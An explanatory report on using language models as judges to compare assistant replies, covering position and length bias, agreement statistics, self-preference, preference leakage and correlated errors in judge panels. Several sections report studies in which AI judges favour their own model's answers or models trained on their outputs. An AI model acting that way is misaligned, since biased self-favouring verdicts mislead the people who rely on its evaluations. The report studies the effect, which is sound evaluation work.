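The judge prompt in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) would also suit the retailer. It describes the judge as an impartial evaluator and includes the user's request and two responses, labelled A and B, without the models' names. The judge writes up to three sentences justifying which response better serves the request, then ends with A, B or tie.

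The software then sends the pair again with the responses swapped. If the judge picks the same model both times, that model wins. If it picks different models, or calls either comparison a tie, the result is a tie.

Suppose the judge clearly prefers D's reply for 30 of 100 messages and C's reply for 20. For the other 50, it picks whichever reply comes first. If D always comes first, D wins 80% of the time. If the judge sees both orders, those 50 comparisons become ties, and D's win rate is 55% when each tie counts as half a win.

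Showing each pair only once, in a random order, requires fewer judgments. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, consider this effective for large numbers of comparisons. D's win rate would still average 55%, but the team wouldn't know which verdicts depended on the order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests having a person look at those cases, which the team couldn't do without identifying them.

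The verdicts become a ranking in the same way as human votes. Han and Kim counted each tie as half a win and calculated Bradley–Terry scores. They also added half a win in each direction for every pair of models, so that a model that wins all its comparisons doesn't get an infinite score.

A judge may need help with questions that have a right answer. In Zheng and colleagues' test with ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and put that solution in the judge's prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in only 3. The retailer could put its refund policy in the judge's prompt for the same reason.

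Examples of good verdicts can help too, but they can also bias the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge had to accept or reject single answers. When most of the examples were accepted answers, it accepted 83% to 86% of answers, 20 to 30 percentage points more than people did. Examples that were mostly rejected answers had little effect.

### Two measures of agreement

Verdict-level agreement is how often the judge and a person choose the same answer. Some of this agreement is luck, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

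kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a reviewer picks D in 60 of 100 comparisons and C in 40, while a judge picks D in 70 and C in 30. They agree on 70 of the comparisons. If their choices were unrelated, they would both pick D 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and both pick C 12% of the time (0.4 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 54%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. A judge that always picked D would agree with the reviewer 60% of the time but have a kappa of zero.

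System-level agreement is how similarly the judge and people rank whole models. One measure of it is Kendall's tau. For every pair of models, someone checks whether the two rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If reviewers rank the retailer's variants D, C, B, A and a judge ranks them D, B, C, A, they disagree only about B and C. Five of the six pairs are in the same order and one isn't, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

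A judge can have a low kappa and a high tau if its disagreements with people are random and cancel out. These disagreements cancel out less reliably when the models are close in quality. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic rankings became much worse when the models performed similarly. The retailer's variants are probably that close.

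### Where the 80% figure comes from

Zheng and colleagues are the main source of the claim that LLM judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. They had six models answer each MT-Bench question and its follow-up. They compared GPT-4's verdicts on the answers with about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students.

| First question of each conversation | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
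|---|---|---|
| All votes, including ties | 66% | 63% |
| Only comparisons where both chose a winner | 85% | 81% |

The 85% figure excludes 36% of the votes, including those where GPT-4 changed its choice when the answers swapped places. The models also differed greatly in quality, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training. GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when two models were close and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A judge can therefore score well on such a test by recognising obviously bad answers.

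When a person and GPT-4 chose differently, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of these cases, and in 34% they were willing to change their vote. The researchers take this as a sign that GPT-4 could help people judge better. It could also mean that people found the explanation persuasive, whether or not it was right.

An LLM judge that agrees with people about one generation of models may not agree with them about the next. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed well with people about earlier stories. Each new pair had one story from a model that reasons before it answers and one from a model that doesn't. People preferred the reasoning model's story 55% of the time, while the judge chose it 98% of the time. Overall, the judge agreed with people 64.9% of the time.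 For stories from DeepSeek's models, it chose the reasoning model's story in 19 of 20 pairs, and its overall preference matched people's 30% of the time.

### Five judges and 4,000 votes

Han and Kim tested whether current judges match the votes on Chatbot Arena. They used 4,000 comparisons from 2025 in which the voter had picked a winner. The comparisons covered nine models and 33 pairs of models. Five judges from three companies compared the same answers in both orders. The researchers had preregistered the study, which means that they fixed their hypotheses and analysis before collecting the verdicts. (They later dropped a sixth judge after seeing some results, for what they describe as logistical reasons.)

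The median kappa was 0.22. The median tau was 0.67, below the 0.8 threshold Han and Kim had set for a stable ranking. Nine models form 36 pairs, so a tau of 0.89 means the judge ordered two pairs differently from the voters. A tau of 0.67 means six pairs, and a tau of 0.17 means 15, which is not much better than a random order.

The researchers also asked how many verdicts it takes to find the voters' favourite. They looked at the 23 pairs in which one model won at least 60% of the votes and drew 1,000 random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts. They considered a sample size large enough if at least 95% of the samples favoured the same model as the full set of votes. This is a lower bar than the significance test in the section on sample sizes, so the numbers are smaller:

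| Source of verdicts | Kappa | Tau | Pairs needing 25 verdicts | Pairs needing 50 or 100 | Pairs where 100 or fewer weren't enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| Human voters | – | – | 15 | 8 | 0 |

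Flash-Lite and Haiku usually needed no more verdicts than people did, and sometimes fewer. This can happen because a judge applies similar standards every time, while each vote comes from a different person. If 60% of voters prefer model A, a sample of 25 votes favours A about 85% of the time. A judge that tends to agree with the majority might pick A in 75% of comparisons, and 25 of its verdicts would almost always favour A. But if another judge picks A in only 45% of comparisons, more verdicts won't help identify A.

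The kappas are low partly because Han and Kim left out votes for a tie, so any tie a judge declared counted as a disagreement. Judges declared ties in 12% to 22% of comparisons. If voters chose the left and right answers equally often, the kappas imply that judges agreed with voters in roughly 54% (Luna) to 70% (Flash-Lite) of the comparisons in which the judge named a winner. The comparable figure for GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena in 2023 was 87%, but the models then were much easier to tell apart, so the drop doesn't mean that judges have got worse.

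Each comparison also had only one voter, whose choice may have been unusual. Miroyan and colleagues' experts agreed with voters 68% of the time when comparing answers from search chatbots, so 70% may be close to the best that any judge could do. Using many judges doesn't remove this limit. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* that the majority vote of 17 judges still differed from the human choice on 34% of Chatbot Arena comparisons.

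Some of the disagreement in Han and Kim's study was systematic, though. Luna scored Anthropic's models about 25 percentage points higher than voters did, while Haiku scored them 10 points lower. All five judges scored models from Mistral and Alibaba lower than voters did.

### Checking one judge with another

A team without human verdicts might repeat the comparison with a judge from another company and trust the result if both judges agree. Han and Kim tested this with the three cheaper judges, Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite, on the 23 pairs where voters had a statistically significant favourite. They counted a judge's result only if it was also significant.

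| Judge or judges | Pairs with a result | Results that matched voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring a second judge raised the average share of results that matched voters from 80% to 90%. All of this gain came from removing Luna's mistakes, and it left 15 of the 23 pairs without a result. Pairing Haiku with Flash-Lite brought no gain because both made the same single mistake.

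Adding a second judge can therefore reveal that one of the two is unreliable, but the team wouldn't know which one. Agreement between the judges also doesn't prove that they are reliable.

The judges often disagreed with the same votes. When Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all named a winner, all three disagreed with the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were independent. They may share a bias, or the voter may have picked an answer that most people would consider worse. One vote per comparison can't distinguish these explanations. But Han and Kim found that the three judges shared only one wrong result among the 23 pairs, which suggests that many of the disagreements came from unusual votes. (The next section covers shared errors and panels of judges.)

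### Why the cheaper judges came closest to voters

Flash-Lite and Haiku matched voters better than Opus and Sonnet, which are larger and more capable. Han and Kim suggest that larger models may give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they didn't test this.

If they are right, a better judge can have a lower kappa. Suppose voters pick the more accurate answer in 70 of 100 comparisons and the better-presented one in the other 30. A judge that always picks the more accurate answer agrees with voters in only 70 comparisons, while a judge that copies the voters' choices agrees in all 100 but picks the less accurate answer in 30. Arena's own fact-checks showed only a weak correlation between how much voters liked a model and how accurate it was, which makes this plausible.

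But the larger models may have had different biases. For instance, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine models, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both ranked it fourth. The two judges may have recognised good answers that voters overlooked, or favoured a model from their own company.

The judges' settings also differed, as Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna didn't reason. Han and Kim can't say whether Luna did badly because it didn't reason. Haiku did well without reasoning, so a lack of reasoning alone doesn't make a judge unreliable, but it could still have hurt Luna.

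The retailer should choose a judge whose choices match its customers' choices if it wants to predict which replies they will like. It should test the judge on replies that a specialist has already checked if it wants to find out which ones follow the refund policy.

### Judging professional work

Arena's voters are mostly not experts, and they often judge answers in moments. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) instead had experts from 44 occupations judge tasks from their own occupation, comparing the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which. The tasks, such as writing a legal memo or preparing a spreadsheet, take a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour.

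OpenAI also built an automated grader based on GPT-5 and tested it on 220 of the tasks. To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a score of 1 if it favoured the model, 0 if it favoured the professional and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = 1 − |expert's score − grader's score|

The automated grader's average agreement with experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between two experts. If the expert picks the model's work and the grader declares a tie, that counts as half an agreement.

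The grader is further from matching an expert than the five-point gap suggests, because a grader that declared every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The grader's score was about three-quarters of the way from 50% to the experts' score.

Patwardhan and colleagues found that the automated grader agreed with experts most on the work of weaker models, which was easy to tell from a professional's. It agreed with them less on the work of strong OpenAI models, which may be a sign of self-preference. It also couldn't reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, because it had no internet access, ran only Python, sometimes displayed fonts incorrectly and processed sounds other than speech poorly.

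Models have improved a lot since that test. The best model matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time in the original results, and about 74% of the time in OpenAI's 2026 conference poster on *GDPval*, which still described the grader as experimental. If agreement between the grader and humans falls as models improve, the 65.7% figure may overstate how often they would agree on current models' work.

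Artificial Analysis publishes its own ranking based on the same 220 tasks. Its scores come from blind comparisons between models, according to its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* fixes one DeepSeek model's score at 1,600 and assigns the comparisons to a panel of judges. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an accountant or a nurse preferred the model's work.

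Agreement can be much higher when the judge answers a narrower question. *MKA* (2026), another test of professional work, had an automated grader check each document against a list of specific requirements, such as a correct total or a required field. The grader's kappa with experts was 0.91, which corresponds to agreement on about 96% of the checks. The experts also agreed with each other almost every time, because the requirements were objective. The retailer would probably get more reliable verdicts by asking a judge "Does this reply give the correct return period?" than by asking which reply is better.

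### Position, length and formatting

Early LLM judges often favoured whichever answer came first. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for only 65% of the pairs and favoured the first answer in 30%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75%.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) reports that this bias has become negligible. Soumik showed five newer judges 50 pairs of identical answers, and the share of verdicts for the first answer was never more than four percentage points above the share for the second. But this is an easier test, because a judge can see that the answers are identical and declare a tie, which the judges in Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study could already do.

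Han and Kim's results suggest that order still matters when the answers differ. Swapping the answers changed between 11% and 21% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Some of these changes could be random, but not all of them. Flash-Lite gave the same final verdict every time Han and Kim repeated a comparison, yet swapping the answers changed its choice in 14% of cases. The retailer should therefore keep running each comparison in both orders.

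Judges differ more in how they react to length. Soumik made 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. The table subtracts the share of verdicts for the shorter answer from the share for the longer one. It also compares the same content with and without markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold text and lists:

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for markdown |
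|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +40 points | +76 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +24 points | +72 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −12 points | +68 points |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +44 points | +40 points |
| GPT-4o | −4 points | +10 points |

When Soumik had cut off the shorter answer, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

Human reviewers also like long, well-formatted answers, so the judges' preference for them is only a problem for predicting human choices if it is stronger than people's. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people on the same pairs of answers and found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer about 11 percentage points more often than people did. Soumik asked two people to judge 30 of the markdown pairs, and they preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With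 only 30 pairs, the human figure could be off by 18 points in either direction, so the judge at 73% may not prefer markdown more than people do, but the judges with the strongest preferences clearly do.

*Auditing the Judge*, by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University, looked for such biases without deciding in advance what they would be. The researchers began with cases where a judge and people had chosen different answers, and looked for features that could explain why. They then took cases where the judge and people agreed, rewrote answers to change one feature and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* gives the average share of verdicts that changed:

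| Feature | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Comprehensive list | 28.6% |
| Focus on implementation | 19.6% |
| Professional tone | 15.4% |
| Technical jargon | 8.3% |
| Narrative structure | 7.9% |

GPT-4o was especially sensitive to lists, which changed 39.4% of its verdicts. In a separate test, altering an answer's length changed 36.6%. This seems to conflict with Soumik's finding that length and markdown hardly affected GPT-4o's verdicts. But a comprehensive list changes more than the markup, because it can make an answer look more thorough or leave out the explanation that connects its points. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore have been reasonable, and the same rewrites might have changed people's verdicts too.

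The researchers also estimated how much each feature influenced a judge and subtracted that influence from its verdicts, much as Arena's style control does for human votes. EconoTimes reports that this corrected about 32% of the changes caused by bias.

Soumik prompted judges to score each answer on five criteria and reason step by step before choosing, and ran every comparison in both orders. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. Flash's kappa was 0.55, far higher than any in Han and Kim's study. The difference is probably due more to MT-Bench than to the judge, because MT-Bench's six models are so easy to tell apart.

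*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length, or cutting the longer answer so that it is at most 20% longer than the shorter one. Cutting is risky for the retailer because the refund instructions may be at the end of D's reply.

### Cost and time

Han and Kim paid about $157 for all their judging. The main test alone used 50,000 responses, so each response cost about 0.3 cents to judge. At that price, the retailer could run its 360 comparisons in both orders for about $2. A person working at the pace of Zheng and colleagues' graduate students would need 18 to 30 hours, which would cost $540 to $900 at $30 an hour.

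More capable judges cost more, but still far less than human judges. Soumik paid about 0.1 cents per comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4, and Flash agreed with people slightly more often than Sonnet did.

The difference is even larger for expert work. To score one model on GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks. At an hour per comparison, that is almost 2,000 hours of experts' time, or somewhat less if an expert ranked several pieces of work together.

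These savings are worthwhile only if the judge suits the task, and testing that takes some human work. Han and Kim recommend using a small set of human verdicts to find out which judge matches people. Collecting 100 verdicts would take the retailer five to eight hours. That many would usually be enough to distinguish a judge that agrees with reviewers 70% of the time from one that agrees 54%, but not from one that agrees 64%.

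The retailer should collect these verdicts on replies from C and D, the two variants it needs to choose between. If it used C and the much weaker variant A instead, almost any judge would look reliable.

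## Can a model be trusted to grade other models?

Suppose the retailer is thinking of changing suppliers. It builds variant E, which has D's instructions but runs on another company's model, and compares the two using its LLM judge, which runs on the same model as D. If the judge picks D in 65% of comparisons, D may write better replies, or the judge may favour replies from its own model, a bias researchers call self-preference.

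Google warns in its guidance on LLM judges that they may give higher scores to models related to them (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). This risk is much smaller when the retailer compares C with D, because both run on the same model and the judge would probably favour them equally. It is greater when the variants come from different companies.

### Why self-preference is hard to measure

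The 2024 paper *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* describes self-preference as a judge scoring its own outputs higher than others' when human annotators consider them equally good. The equal-quality condition matters because a strong model judging its own answers against a weak model's may pick its own 90% of the time and be right every time.

A researcher therefore needs another way to tell which answer is better, such as people's votes or questions with known answers. Where neither is available, the researcher can have the judge compare answers of about equal quality, so that a difference in quality is unlikely to explain its choice.

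### Comparing judges with human voters

In September 2026, Arena reported that LLM judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose those responses. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's responses in 40% of comparisons, a judge running on that model would choose them in 68%.

Arena has a commercial interest in this result, because it sells evaluations based on human votes. It also offers AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on millions of those votes. According to Arena, this model predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges.

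A judge's results can also differ from human votes for reasons other than self-preference. Suppose D's reply is better for 70 of 100 messages, and voters recognise the better reply 80% of the time. They choose D 62 times (56 times when D is better and 6 times when it isn't). A perfect judge would choose D 70 times. If that judge ran on D's model, its eight extra votes for D would look like self-preference. LLM judges may also share preferences that most people don't have, such as the strong preference for markdown that Soumik measured in four of five judges.

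*PRIMEAPE* deals with both problems by adding six control judges. It calculates how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for the control judges. For example, if people choose D 50% of the time, D's own judge 62% and the control judges 58%, only 4 of the 12 extra percentage points count as self-preference.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) made a similar subtraction for answers from three models and found no self-preference. The remaining differences ranged from −0.035 to +0.028 standard deviations, well within what chance would produce. But in *Play Favorites* (2025), Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues found self-preference when they compared judges with expert ratings of nine models on almost 600 prompts. The preference also extended to other models from the judge's developer.

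### Questions with known answers

Human votes are a poor guide when voters can't tell which answer is right. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used maths, factual knowledge and programming questions whose answers they could check. They found that much of the models' preference for their own answers was justified. When Llama 3 70B preferred its own answer on one set of maths problems, that answer was correct about 95% of the time.

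That figure is weak evidence that a judge is impartial. Suppose only one of two answers is right in each of 100 comparisons, and the judge's own answer is the right one in 95. A judge that always voted for itself would be justified 95% of the time. Its bias would be visible only in the other five comparisons, where its own answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers in such cases.

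A judge may vote for its own wrong answer without being biased. If it can't solve a problem, it may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is correct, and it will then pick its own about half the time by chance. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov et al., 2026) controls for this by having the judge compare its own wrong answer with another model's correct one, then repeating the comparison with a third model's wrong answer to the same question in place of the judge's. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 50% of the time and the third model's 45% of the time, only the five-point difference is self-preference.

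Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control. Only 51% of the results stayed statistically significant, and only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The average hides large differences between judges:

| Judge | Task | Cases | Chose its own wrong or worse answer | Difference from the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU (multiple choice) | 58 | 65.4% | +23.3 points |
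| Qwen2.5 72B | MMLU | 50 | 62.0% | +19.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 145 | 35.5% | +0.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MMLU | 210 | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

The 2024 paper that made self-preference well known had models judge news summaries. With the control applied to that task, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, so this result depends on another LLM judge. The larger Llama and Qwen models still strongly preferred their own answers. All the judges in the table are old, but the link between size and self-preference is a reason not to assume that newer, more capable judges are fair.

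Chen and colleagues had reported that asking judges to reason before they choose reduced self-preference, but with the new control, this reasoning sometimes increased it, especially in Qwen models.

A judge's ignorance can harm the retailer as much as self-preference can. According to a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2024 paper, a judge grades an answer by, in effect, answering the question again and comparing the results, so it is likely to repeat its own model's mistakes and accept them.

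Suppose D and E each misstate the refund policy in 20 of 100 replies, but on different messages. When E is wrong, D's judge usually identifies the correct reply, picking D 18 times out of 20. When D is wrong, the judge lacks the same information D does, so it chooses at random and picks D 10 times out of 20. It splits the other 60 comparisons evenly. D then wins 58 of 100 comparisons, although both variants are equally accurate.

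Roytburg and colleagues wouldn't call this self-preference, because the judge would be just as likely to miss D's mistakes if another model had made them. The retailer would still be wrong to conclude that D is better. Giving the judge the refund policy should prevent most of these errors, and a judge from a third company may at least have different gaps in its knowledge.

### Pairs of equal quality

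Many prompts have no answer key, so in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score, from 0 to 10, the answers that 20 other models gave to 100 questions. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by 0.25 or less. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar.

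They then measured how often each model chose its own answer from these pairs. To account for the model's general preferences, they subtracted a baseline measured on pairs that didn't include its own answers. Because a judge that guessed at random would have looked fair, they also left out any judge that picked the better answer less than 80% of the time when the scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

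More capable models were often no fairer than weaker ones, and some were less fair. Having judges compare the answers on one quality at a time reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. The retailer could easily do the same by asking the judge separately about accuracy, clarity and tone.

This method's weak point is its claim that the answers are equally good. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold for counting two answers as equal, so some of the "equal" pairs probably had a better answer. Three human experts also grouped 1,000 answers by quality. Their groups matched the automated labels on 79.8% of pairs, which is fairly good given that the researchers had chosen difficult cases.

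### The same answer, ranked by eight judges

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided the need to match answers by keeping the answer the same and changing the judge. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked in the course of their work. Each model then ranked all eight answers from first to last without seeing who had written them. The researchers calculated the bias for each answer as follows:

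rank bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. An answer that moves up one place beats one more of its seven competitors, so this bias adds about 17 percentage points to its win rate (1.22 / 7).

The other judges were also LLMs, so their rankings aren't necessarily correct, and a model that placed its own answer higher than they did may have been right. But the models can't all have been right, because the average place among eight answers has to be 4.5, and a bias of 1.22 means that judges put their own answers at about 3.4 on average. The true bias may be slightly larger, because one of the seven other judges always came from the same company as the model that wrote the answer and may have favoured that answer too.

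The bias was smaller in simulated consultations, where each model played a doctor talking to a patient. Judges ranked their own model's conversations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than other judges did, which is equivalent to about eight points of win rate.

Self-preference almost disappears on some other tasks. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, 2026) tested four models on revised texts that had to follow checkable instructions. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) found that judges only slightly favoured stories from their own model family. A judge may be less biased when it can check each requirement, but that wouldn't explain the result for stories.

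Since the size of the effect varies so much, the retailer should measure it on its own messages. It could have D's model, E's model and an unrelated model judge the same replies. If they give D win rates of 65%, 45% and 54%, the choice of judge affects the result more than the difference between the variants does. This test needs no human verdicts, though it can't show which judge is right.

### Does hiding the author help?

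Blinding alone doesn't remove self-preference. The judges in the medical study showed this bias even though they didn't know who had written each answer, and telling them reduced it slightly, by 0.094 places.

A judge may recognise its own style. A 2024 paper found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own texts from those of people and other models better than chance. The better the researchers trained models to recognise their own texts, the more the models preferred those texts.

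This suggests disguising the text. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced self-preference, but that it came back when differences in style were removed more thoroughly. This may be because a judge also agrees with the content of its own answer, which remains after the style has gone. Disguising replies would also be awkward for the retailer, because it wants to compare wording and tone too.

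### Judges related through training data

A judge can be related to a variant even if they come from different companies. Suppose the retailer wants a cheaper assistant, so it trains a small Qwen model, variant F, on 10,000 replies by GPT-6 Astra. It then uses Astra as the judge. F has learned to write like Astra, so the judge may favour F's replies much as it would favour its own.

This problem is called preference leakage. Li and colleagues (*Preference Leakage*, 2026) found it across several LLMs and benchmarks, and concluded that it is harder to detect than other known biases of LLM judges. A team that only checks whether the judge and the variant have the same name would miss it.

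If the retailer trained F itself, it can look up which model wrote the training replies and use a different judge. If it bought F from a supplier that won't disclose the training data, it can run judges from several companies and see whether one rates F unusually highly. That judge could still be right, so a reviewer should read some of the replies on which the judges differ.

### How much are nine judges worth?

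A common way to compensate for one judge's faults is to ask several judges and follow the majority. This works best when their mistakes are unrelated, because the majority will usually outvote a judge that is wrong, but it achieves little when the judges make the same mistakes.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested this with nine judge models from seven companies. In the main test, the judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct.

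Kohli then estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ (phi) is the average correlation between two judges' errors. φ is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same questions. In the main test, φ was 0.391. Suppose two judges each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. They would both be wrong on about 9 questions if their errors were unrelated, but on about 17 with a correlation of 0.391.

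For nine judges, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Three such judges are worth 1.7 votes and a hundred are worth 2.5. The total never exceeds 1 / φ, or about 2.6, however many judges the team adds.

The formula follows from how averaging reduces noise. Averaging k unrelated votes divides the variance, which is the square of the standard error, by k. If the votes are correlated, each one shares some of its error with the other k − 1, and the variance of the average is 1 + (k − 1)φ times as large. The number of effective votes is the number of unrelated votes whose average would have the same variance.

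Kohli calculated that the majority would have been right about 94% of the time if the judges had erred independently. It was right only 72.0% of the time. Two further tests gave similar results:

| Test | Effective votes | Majority correct | Best single judge correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main test | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second source | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |

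More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes hardly helped. Kohli tried giving accurate judges more weight and, separately, estimating each judge's typical errors and correcting for them. These methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even with access to the correct answers.

Comparing a panel with the best single judge slightly understates the panel's value, because a team needs human verdicts to know which judge is best. In the main test, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than a randomly chosen judge. A panel is therefore a reasonable precaution for a team that doesn't know which judge to trust.

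*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automated labelling for online shops, combined 21 judges, some of which were the same model with different prompts. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. The average error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. A retailer that can afford one more judge therefore has more reason to add another company's model than to try another prompt.

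Model judges from different companies still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges would, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors.

The same paper warns against treating every judge's vote as an independent observation, a mistake teams can also make with human reviewers. If ten judges compare D and E on 100 messages, counting the 1,000 votes as independent gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points for a win rate near 50%. If all ten judges always agreed, the standard error would be 5 points, and the true figure lies between the two.

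Correlated errors do less harm when the aim is to rank whole models, provided the errors affect all models equally. In *PeerRank*, a project by the AI company Caura.ai, 12 models graded one another. According to the press release *Caura.ai Introduces PeerRank*, the scores that models received from others correlated at 0.90 with their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while the scores they gave themselves correlated at only 0.54. Caura.ai has a stake in this result because it sells a product that combines several models, but the result fits the evidence that judges are least reliable on their own answers.

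### Can a panel remove self-preference?

A panel can reduce self-preference if most of its judges are unrelated to the variants. Suppose D and E are equally good, but D's own judge picks D 67% of the time, in line with the bias in the medical study. The retailer adds two unrelated judges that each pick D half the time. If the three vote independently, the majority picks D about 58.5% of the time, which halves the bias from 17 percentage points to 8.5.

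Replacing D's judge with one unrelated to D or E would remove the bias. Adding E's own judge might also balance it, but only if both judges favoured their own model equally. Ansari and colleagues found that the strength of the bias varied substantially between judges.

### What majorities and merged answers hide

A majority vote counts a narrow win as much as a unanimous one. Suppose nine judges compare D and E on 100 messages, preferring D by 5 votes to 4 on 60 of them and E by 9 to 0 on the other 40. D wins 60% of the messages but only 33% of the votes (300 of 900). The retailer would want to know about those 40 messages before releasing D.

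A majority can also outvote the only judge that detects a serious mistake. If eight judges choose D's reply for its warm promise of a refund and the ninth rejects it because the policy forbids the refund, D still wins that comparison. The retailer could have a specialist read an outvoted judge's reasons whenever those reasons mention a factual error.

An aggregator that merges the replies from C, D, E and F into one hides even more. If C gives the return period as 14 days and D as 30, the aggregator has to choose one or leave the period out, and a reviewer who sees only the merged reply won't know that the variants disagreed. The aggregator may also favour the draft from its own model family, and there would be no verdicts to check for this bias.

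A merged reply may well be better than any of the four drafts, so the retailer can treat the whole system as another variant and compare it with D in the usual way. It should also consider the cost, because every customer message would need five model responses instead of one.

### When all the judges disagree with the voter

One objection to all these comparisons with people is that a single voter is also unreliable. When several judges all pick D and one voter picks E, the judges may well be right, as they probably often were in Han and Kim's study.

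Kohli's results give a rough idea of how much to trust a unanimous panel. All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions in the main test, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. If the judges had been independent, it would have been right 99.99% of the time.

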